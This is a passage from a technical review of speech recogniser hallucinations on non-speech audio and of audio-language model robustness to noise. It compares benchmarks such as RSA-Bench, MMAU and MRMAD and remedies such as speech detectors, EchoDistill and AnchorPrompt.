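Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 clips without speech, including everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence. The model output words for 40.3% of them. The most common output was "thank you" (25% of the invented texts), followed by "thanks for watching" (10%). The ten most common made up more than half. Some invented texts were subtitle credits, which reflects Whisper's training on video transcripts. Cutting the same clip to a different length often changed the text.

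They then took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added sounds before the speech, after it or both. In one version the speech itself stayed clean, and in the other the noise also ran underneath it at an SNR of 9 dB. The share of clips with invented text was:

| Length of added sound | Sound alone | Sound around clean speech | Sound around and under speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
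| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |

The first column counts any words, but the other two count only loops and phrases from a list of known inventions. Noise underneath the speech made little difference. The length of the stretch without speech did matter, which fits both the pauses in the 2024 audit and the damage from noise gaps in WildASR. Silence was nearly as harmful as noise, with invented text in 17.1% of clips with silence and 21.1% of clips with noise. A long run of zeros from a faulty recorder could therefore cause invented text too, although the shortest silence tested was one second and most recorder drops are far shorter.

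In September 2026, Zolkepli tested Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. Large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate was 100% for all three groups. The older large-v2 did worse on every group, and the smaller turbo version did slightly better. The room-tone figure is rough because one clip changes it by 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may contain singing.

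These rates are much higher than 40.3%, partly because the sounds differ, but the software around the model also affects the rate. Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and OpenAI's software can use this estimate to discard the text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports a rate of 76.1% for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K with this check on, compared with the 99.97% that Wang and colleagues got. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the settings and a definition of what counts as output.

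### Real earnings calls

Tests on clips without speech leave open how often recognisers invent text when somebody is talking. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people check the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. They deliberately chose difficult clips, those on which the recognisers disagreed most. Two annotators listened to each clip and marked any text that did not correspond in sound to the audio, and a third settled disagreements. The share of clips with invented text was:

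| Recogniser | Clips with invented text |
| --- | --- |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 29.4% |
| Canary Flash | 30.4% |
| Canary | 33.6% |
| Parakeet | 33.7% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% |

NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet also invented text, so the problem is not specific to OpenAI's models. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use because of how the clips were selected, and they cannot be compared with the audit's 1.4%. The annotators also counted stray words such as "you" and "okay", which were among the most common inventions for all seven models. None of the seven is a CTC model, so the test does not show whether CTC models invent less text on real speech.

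The language model GPT-4o mini rated how badly each piece of invented text distorted the meaning. Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large-v3 mostly added harmless fillers, but more than a quarter of their inventions were rated severe. The share was above 38% for both Canary models and Whisper large-v2.

Some transcripts with invented text had word error rates as low as 6.25%, or one error for every sixteen words. Error rates for transcripts with and without inventions overlapped heavily. Barański and colleagues also tested automatic detectors on Whisper large-v3. A simple classifier that used the decoder's internal values did best, with an F1 score of 56.1%. GPT-4o mini reached only 40.7%, although it could compare each transcript with the correct text. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) also got their best single-method results from the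 decoder's internal values, and did better still by combining them with measures of the text.

### A failure inside the encoder

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for where in a recogniser the transcript stops following the audio. They used two NVIDIA recognisers with Conformer encoders, a CTC model with 18 processing blocks and an RNN-T model with 17. They skipped one block at a time, passing its input straight to the next stage, and transcribed 200 clips from each of seven WildASR conditions. They counted how often the transcript diverged from the correct text, which nearly always meant that the two shared no run of four words.

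Skipping a block in the middle raised the divergence rate by at most 8.5 percentage points. Skipping the last block raised it by 94 to 99 points in the CTC model and 42 to 88 points in the RNN-T model, depending on the condition. Letters also became much easier to read from the CTC model's internal values in its last two blocks.

A language model then judged 354 transcripts from these and related experiments, including 120 made without the last block. None contained fluent invented text. Without its last block, the CTC model mostly produced fragments such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air", while the RNN-T model got stuck in loops.

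Both models therefore need the last block to produce a usable transcript, but this does not show that invented text in ordinary use begins there. Sayed and colleagues call the loss of contact with the audio a precondition for hallucination, which goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they broke the models artificially and did not trace any naturally occurring invented text to its source. Removing the last block also gives the output stage values in a form it never received in training, and this mismatch may cause some of the collapse. Sayed and colleagues reject this objection, arguing that the output stage still gets the last block's output, but that is true only when they skip an earlier block.

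Naturally occurring invented text was rare in both models. The divergence rule flagged 185 CTC transcripts and 116 RNN-T transcripts out of about 10,000 each, but the judge found fluent invention in only one of the flagged CTC transcripts and eight of the flagged RNN-T transcripts. Most of the rest were ordinary errors in short sentences, where one wrong word can leave no run of four correct words.

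Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, ran a similar test on Whisper large-v3 with a different result. They passed the values from earlier encoder layers straight to the decoder. With values from about layers 20 to 27 of 32, the decoder sometimes wrote a grammatical sentence that began like the speech but then departed from it. In one recording the speaker says "Yes, I need repose", and the output was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." With values from later layers, the decoder mostly produced repeating text, until the last two layers restored the correct text.

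Similar damage produced fragments or loops in the Conformer models and occasional fluent sentences in Whisper. This fits the idea that inventing sentences depends on a decoder that is good at writing text, but the evidence is only suggestive because the models also differ in size and training data.

### What the remedies gain and lose

The simplest remedy is the speech detector that many dictation apps already run before recognition. In their January 2025 study, Barański and colleagues compared this with other remedies on speech surrounded by new sounds. The word error rates for Whisper large-v3 were:

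| Remedy | Clean speech, sound around it | Sound around and under speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Skipping silences over 20 seconds | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| Removing loops and known phrases | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero speech detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Silero, then removing loops and phrases | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The choice of detector mattered more than the decision to use one. Silero, however, classified only 61% of the everyday sounds in ESC-50 correctly, according to Wang and colleagues. Detectors can also remove real speech, and in the dictation tests Silero discarded much of the whispering.

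Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured the loss of real speech alongside the gain. They averaged large-v3's hallucination rate over three collections of sounds and used clear audiobook readings for the speech:

| Remedy | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate on speech | Speech clips rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default settings | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Stricter no-speech threshold (0.5 instead of 0.6) | 46.0% | 4.2% | 0.08% |
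| Phrase filter | 44.1% | not given | not given |
| WhisperX, with a speech detector | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Editing internal values when speech seems unlikely | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Editing internal values always | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

Speech detection did best overall, although audiobook readers speak clearly, and quiet or whispered speech would be a harder test.

**Confidence thresholds** require no extra computation. OpenAI's no-speech check has a default threshold of 0.6. On the medium-sized model, lowering it to 0.4 cut the hallucination rate from 29.5% to 13.1% but raised the share of real speech clips rejected from 0.14% to 0.80%. Lowering it to 0.5 barely helped large-v3, as the table shows, so developers have to tune the threshold for each model. Zolkepli also points out that vLLM, a common program for running models on servers, does not offer this threshold or Whisper's other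 checks.

**Phrase filters** delete known inventions from the transcript, but they can also delete real speech because people do say these phrases. The January 2025 list leaves out "thank you", the most frequent invention, because it is too common in ordinary English. That study reports no remaining inventions after filtering, but it defined an invention as a loop or a phrase from the same list, so the word error rate is the better measure.

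Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list from a much smaller set of sounds, which may be why their filter removed so little. Zolkepli compiled 40,891 phrases in 100 languages and found that 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on speech-free clips exactly matched one of them. About a fifth of its outputs on clips with speech also matched, and deleting those could remove real words. The filter is therefore safest on clips that a detector has already found to be free of speech, but software could just output no text for those clips.

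Wang and colleagues reduced Whisper's inventions by **retraining** only the three of 20 attention heads (parallel parts of each decoder layer) that contributed most to them. They used 105 hours of sounds paired with empty transcripts. The hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K, a set of city sounds, fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, while the error rate on audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder in this way cut the hallucination rate to 0.01% but raised the error rate on speech to 100%. The gain on other sounds may be smaller, because they chose the heads and the length of training on the same city sounds that they used for the final test.

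Zolkepli shows that audiobooks alone are a poor check on retraining. One published version of turbo, retrained for Malay with added sounds, had become less likely to write anything at all. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the 1,168 clips of other sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original. But when synthetic voices actually spoke phrases such as "thank you for watching", it recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for the original.

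Zolkepli's remedy is to train on both kinds of clip, sounds with empty transcripts and the same phrases genuinely spoken. Across 33 pairs of retrained models, adding the spoken phrases reduced invention in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. One pair gave these results:

| Model | Speech-free clips with words | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English audiobooks | Character error rate, 58 languages |
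| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Retrained without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Retrained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

The first column overstates how often the original model invents text in everyday use, since Zolkepli collected many of these clips because the model had failed on them. The spoken phrases used in training and testing were synthetic, so retraining may help less with real speakers. The better of the two retrained models still invented text on nearly half the clips, and it became less accurate across the 58 languages.

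**Editing internal values** needs no retraining. Glazer and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate speech from non-speech perfectly using the values in most of Whisper's decoder layers, even for sounds that Whisper had turned into words. Whisper evidently computes the distinction but doesn't use it in its output. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's values for sounds that did and did not lead to invented text, then removed the part that differed most. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the encoder instead and cut large-v3's rate of invented text from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Because such edits can reject real speech, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments and marking them for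 a second transcription or a human check.

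## Models that answer questions about noisy audio, 2025 and 2026

An audio-language model answers questions about a recording, such as which animal made a noise, whether a speaker sounds annoyed, or what 660 minus 458 is when someone asks aloud. Noise can make the answer wrong even when the model would transcribe nearly every word correctly.

### From sound to answer

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as three parts in a row. An audio encoder, often taken from Whisper, turns the sound into a sequence of vectors. A connector, usually a much smaller network, converts them into the kind of vector a language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then takes the converted audio and the written question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece.

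These models process the audio without transcribing it first, so noise reaches the language model along with the speech. If a recogniser passed only text to the language model, any noise that changed no words would be lost.

*When Silence Matters* (2025) tests models that reason over text while also receiving an irrelevant audio clip, so they have nothing to mishear. Silence, noise and everyday sounds all disrupted the answers, and longer or louder clips did more harm. Silence was about as disruptive as artificial noise. Changing the prompt didn't help. Taking the most common of several answers made the results more stable but required running the model several times.

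### One to four noises at once

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-Bench*, tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on speech mixed with sounds from four environments:

- Pasture: cows, dogs, hens and sheep.
- Extreme weather: rain, wind, thunderstorms and wind chimes.
- Classroom: a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking.
- Outdoors: children playing, birdsong, streams and footsteps on grass.

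The software picks one to four noise recordings from an environment, repeats or cuts each to the length of the speech, and adds them all to the speech. It then clips any sample outside the range −1 to 1, which can distort the loudest mixtures further.

The paper doesn't make the noise level clear. Its formula scales each noise clip to the RMS of the speech, which would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB with one noise source, −3 dB with two and −6 dB with four. But the text then sets the scaling factor to 1, which, taken literally, leaves each clip at its original level. In that case, the differences between environments partly reflect how loud the original clips were.

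There are six tasks. A program scored the transcripts and the sums, and GPT-4o mini graded the other answers from 0 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the outdoor sounds:

| Task | Clean | 1 source | 2 sources | 3 sources | 4 sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribing audiobooks (word error rate) | 1.7% | 5.7% | 48.4% | 259.6% | 557.2% |
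| Naming the speaker's gender | 95.9% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| Naming the emotion | 47.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 33.4% | 34.1% |
| Solving spoken sums | 91% | 63% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| Questions about a spoken passage | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| Following spoken instructions | 82.6% | 70.2% | 58.4% | 41.4% | 17.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise harms reasoning far more than perception, but as I read the table, the losses don't divide that way. Scores on emotion, which they class as perception, fell 13 points with a single noise source, while scores on questions about a passage, which they class as reasoning, didn't fall until the third. Across all eleven models, one source lowered the median score from 75% to 43% on sums and from 52% to 30% on emotion, but only from 81.4% to 80.8% on passages.

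The size of the drop seems to depend more on how much of the recording the answer needs. "Six hundred sixty minus four hundred fifty-eight" has eight words, and an error in almost any of them makes the answer wrong. If the model mishears each word independently at its transcription error rate, it gets all eight right 87% of the time at the clean rate of 1.7%, and 63% of the time at 5.7%. Scaling the clean score of 91% by the ratio of these two probabilities predicts about 65% with one noise source, close to the measured 63%. The same calculation for another model, Step-Audio-2, predicts 55%, compared with a measured 47%. The estimate is rough, since the sums and the audiobooks are different recordings and some words are harder to recognize than others. Still, transcription errors could account for most of the first drop, without a separate failure of reasoning.

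Two of the published failures illustrate the difference. Asked for 33.4 minus 32.56, a model repeated both numbers correctly and then answered 0.83 instead of 0.84. Asked for 660 minus 458, a model worked out the area of a circle. Only the second looks like lost sound. (The first may have had little to do with the noise, because Zhang and colleagues do not show the model's answer to the clean recording.)

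Models can also cite background sounds as evidence for their answers. One model called a speaker playful and cited birdsong that the testers had added. The grader gave the answer full marks because the correct answer was "positive".

The very high word error rates also arose because some models stopped transcribing in heavy noise and either repeated one word or discussed what the speaker had said, much as speech recognisers loop or invent text. Three of the eleven models had error rates of 23% to 50% even on clean audiobooks, so noise does not explain all of their errors.

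With three noise sources, Qwen3-Omni solved 72% of the sums in the classroom, 44% in the pasture, 29% in extreme weather and 18% outdoors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typing and ticking leave quiet moments when the speech can be heard, whereas rain covers all of it and children's voices resemble the target speech. This is plausible but hard to check because the noise levels are uncertain. Cleaning the audio lowered accuracy, as it usually did for strong recognisers. With four classroom noise sources, Qwen2-Audio solved 26% of the sums from the noisy audio and between 4% and 18% after cleaning with four different programs.

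### Lost sound or guesswork

A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly in heavy noise may not have used the sound at all. One question in MMAU, a widely used set about speech, music and other sounds, asks for the source of the "moo" sound. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, measured how common this is by giving eight models the questions without any audio. They also tested the language models from which the eight had been built. The average accuracies were:

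| Question set | With audio | Without audio | Original language model | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% |

Noise that completely destroyed the sound would therefore lower the average MMAU score by about 24 points, from 69% to about 45%. A fall to 57% would mean that the model had lost about half of what the audio contributed.

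He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, replaced the clips with 30 seconds of silence, and five models averaged 49.8% on MMAU. Foo and colleagues also tested two of those models. Silence is a less clean control than leaving the audio out, because silence itself affects answers. He and colleagues also found that 54.8% of their 571,118 training questions could be answered from silence by at least two of three models, so a model trained on such questions often gets the right answer without using the sound.

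Many questions also need only a piece of the clip. When Foo and colleagues gave the models half of each recording, accuracy on MMAU fell from 65.9% to 64.6% for music, from 72.8% to 68.3% for other sounds and from 67.2% to 57.5% for speech. They report that only 3% to 4% of the questions that need audio need the whole clip. That figure is probably too low, because they count a question as answerable from a fragment if a model answers it correctly from any one of several fragments, and a model that guesses among four options several times will sometimes be right by luck.

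*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) added white noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 to −20 dB and, separately, silenced 20% to 100% of each clip in scattered chunks. Qwen2.5-Omni and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 kept most of their accuracy down to 0 dB and with up to 60% of the clip silenced.

The two models also wrote out their reasoning, and another language model rated how closely it matched their reasoning about the clean clip, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). On completely silent MMAU clips, Audio Flamingo 3 still scored 3.65, often because it described sounds that were not there. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.39 on the same clips and 2.35 on clips of animals, where the lower score is better because the model more often wrote that it could hear nothing.

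RSA-Bench's arithmetic questions are harder to guess because the numbers are only in the audio and there are no answer options, so a score of 5% with four sources reflects a failure to use the audio. On its questions about passages, models can draw on general knowledge, which may be one reason why those scores held up so well. When asked how long Luther's theses took to spread through Germany, one model wrote a general history of the Reformation and missed the "two weeks" in the recording.

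### Judging how bad a recording is

A model that could tell how damaged a clip is might be able to tell when not to rely on it. *MRMAD* tests the first ability with 8,400 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. In one task, the model receives a clean clip and a damaged copy and names the kind of damage. In the second, it picks the better or worse of two damaged copies, and in the third, it ranks three damaged copies. The nine kinds of damage include packet loss and background noise at SNRs from 15 down to −10 dB.

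| Listener or model | Naming the damage | Comparing two | Ranking three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 36.6% | 60.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Non-expert listeners | 80.6% | 94.0% | 87.5% |
| Expert listeners | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Most of the 18 models did little better than guessing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the clear exception, and it beat the non-experts at naming the damage. The human scores come from only six people and 168 questions, so the smaller gaps between people and Gemini are weak evidence of a real difference.

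Most models barely used the clean clip, since replacing it with Gaussian noise or removing it changed their scores only slightly on 900 of the naming questions. For four models, the scores of versions that reason at length before answering differed from those of the ordinary versions by less than one point on average in each task.

Some of the information may be lost before it reaches the language model. The benchmark paper used cosine similarity to compare the connector's output vectors for clean and damaged versions of the same clip. In SALMONN, an early open model, the similarity stayed high even when the damage was strong. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell as the damage grew. The comparison included packet loss but not background noise.

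Discarding signs of damage in the audio evidently didn't make SALMONN robust to noise. In RSA-Bench, its word error rate rose from 10.5% to 24.5% with one outdoor noise and to 125% with two. Discarding these signs would be useful if it left the content intact, since a transcript should be the same with or without a hiss.

### EchoDistill: matching the clean answer

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EchoDistill*, train a model on noisy audio to behave as it would on the clean version. The procedure for each training question is:

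1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one, which receives the clean clip, and train the other, which receives the same clip with noise.
2. Have the trained copy write several candidate answers from the noisy clip.
3. Go through each candidate piece by piece. At every step, give both copies the same text so far and compare their probabilities for the next piece.
4. Adjust the trained copy to bring its probabilities closer to those of the frozen one.
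5. Reward correct candidates, with a bonus for those on which the copies agree closely, and make candidates with above-average rewards more likely.
6. After training, discard the frozen copy. The finished model needs only the noisy clip.

The measure of disagreement in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the pieces of the answer:

D = Σ q · ln(q / p)

q is the probability from the clean clip, p is the probability from the noisy one, and the sum runs over possible next pieces. If the clean clip gives "dog" 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, and the noisy clip gives them 0.4 and 0.6, then D = 0.8 · ln 2 + 0.2 · ln(1/3) = 0.33. If training moves the noisy probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, D falls to 0.03. The bonus is proportional to e^(−D), so it rises from 0.72 to 0.97 of its maximum. Only correct answers receive the bonus, because the answer from the clean clip is sometimes wrong.

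Luo and colleagues trained on 14,397 noisy versions of MMAR questions and tested on 3,600 MMAU examples at −10 dB. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 59.33% to 62.94% in noise and from 76.56% to 77.56% on clean audio. The gain closes 21% of the original gap between clean and noisy audio:

(62.94 − 59.33) / (76.56 − 59.33) = 0.21

Ordinary training on noisy clips with the correct answers closed only 4% to 6% of the gap. Two other models gained only 0.2 and 0.9 points from the method. Qwen2.5-Omni's gain shrank in milder noise. On a subset of 1,200 questions, it was 6.0 points at −10 dB, 1.2 at 0 dB and 0.1 at 5 dB, and at 10 dB the trained model did 1.3 points worse. Over 15 other conditions, such as echo, clipping and compression, the trained model did half a point worse on average, a difference that could be chance.

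Luo and colleagues also checked whether the trained model had learned to use the sound better. They asked the same 1,200 questions with the matching noisy clip and with three kinds of wrong audio:

| Audio | Before training | After training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching clip at −10 dB | 57.3% | 63.3% | 6.0 |
| Clip from another question | 54.0% | 60.3% | 6.3 |
| Unrelated audio | 52.0% | 56.9% | 4.9 |
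| Silence | 55.0% | 59.3% | 4.3 |

Before training, the model scored only 2.3 points higher with the matching clip than with silence, a difference that could be chance. At −10 dB it was getting very little from the sound, and its 57% accuracy came mostly from the questions themselves. After training, the advantage over silence was 4.0 points, but accuracy on silence had risen by 4.3, so most of the six-point gain also appears without sound. The most likely reason is that rewarding correct answers makes the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Luo and colleagues claim only that the matching audio contributes to the answers.

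### AnchorPrompt: learning when to refuse

Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorPrompt*, leave the whole model unchanged and train eight extra vectors. For Qwen2.5-Omni that is 28,672 numbers, less than 0.001% of the model's size, and training took 3.3 hours on one graphics processor. It works as follows:

1. Have the frozen model answer each training question from the clean clip, and store the answer even if it is wrong.
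2. Make damaged versions of the clip. White noise goes in at five levels from 20 to −20 dB, and randomly chosen 100 ms chunks become zeros until 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the clip is silent. (The training also includes misleading text and speech.)
3. Use the stored answer as the target for the damaged clips, except at −20 dB and in total silence. There the target is the phrase "CANNOT DETERMINE".
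4. Insert the eight vectors between the audio and the question, and adjust only them until the model tends to give the target.
5. In use, insert the same eight vectors every time, whatever the state of the recording.

The accuracies before and after, with refusals counted as wrong, were:

| Model and question set | Clean | White noise at 10 and 0 dB | 40% and 60% silenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
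| Qwen3-Omni, MMAR | 62.0% → 69.5% | 50.2% → 66.1% | 44.8% → 59.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni, MMAU | 74.8% → 76.7% | 67.2% → 74.7% | 63.8% → 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 54.2% → 62.3% | 46.2% → 56.6% | 39.9% → 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 73.4% → 73.3% | 67.8% → 67.2% | 65.6% → 65.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 57.8% → 59.2% | 53.8% → 53.9% | 50.6% → 53.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.5% → 74.4% | 73.6% → 71.4% | 72.7% → 72.3% |

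Some of these gains come from fewer refusals. A refusal counts as wrong, so a model can raise its accuracy by guessing. On clean audio, Qwen2.5-Omni declined 14.4% of the MMAR questions without the vectors and 0.3% with them. Its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 62.3%, and it would have gained that much if it got 57% of the newly answered questions right. The same may be true in moderate noise, but Mousavi and colleagues give no refusal rates for those levels.

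The effect on refusals was much larger where the audio was useless. Given silent MMAU clips, Audio Flamingo 3 picked an answer every time, Qwen2.5-Omni 73% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 39%. The vectors lowered these rates to 6.7%, 0% and 0%. At −20 dB, they lowered the rates from 28–100% to 8–13%. A written instruction to decline when the evidence is insufficient worked less well. With it, Qwen2.5-Omni still answered 48% of the time on silent clips, and refusals on clean clips rose from 3% to 15.5%.

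The models were trained on both refusal conditions, so these results show that they learned to recognise two particular kinds of clip, not that they can tell in general when evidence is missing. The training targets discourage that general ability. At 80% silence, the model is trained to give the same answer as for the clean clip, even if the question is about a dog that barked only in the silenced part. A better target would depend on whether the relevant sound survived, which can't be determined from the share of audio lost.

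### The faults in each study

The studies cover different parts of what a failing recorder does:

| Study | Static | Background noise | Dropped samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues (RSA-Bench) | No | One to four sources | No |
| *MRMAD* | No | For speech and music | 30 ms packets set to zero |
| Luo and colleagues (EchoDistill) | No | At −10 to 30 dB | No |
| Mousavi and colleagues (AnchorPrompt) | White noise | No | 100 ms chunks set to zero |

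None of them removes single samples or cuts samples out and closes the gap. Zeroing chunks is also a lenient test on question sets like MMAU, where half a clip is often enough to answer the question. Spoken sums with one number silenced would be much harder, because the answer depends on the missing number.
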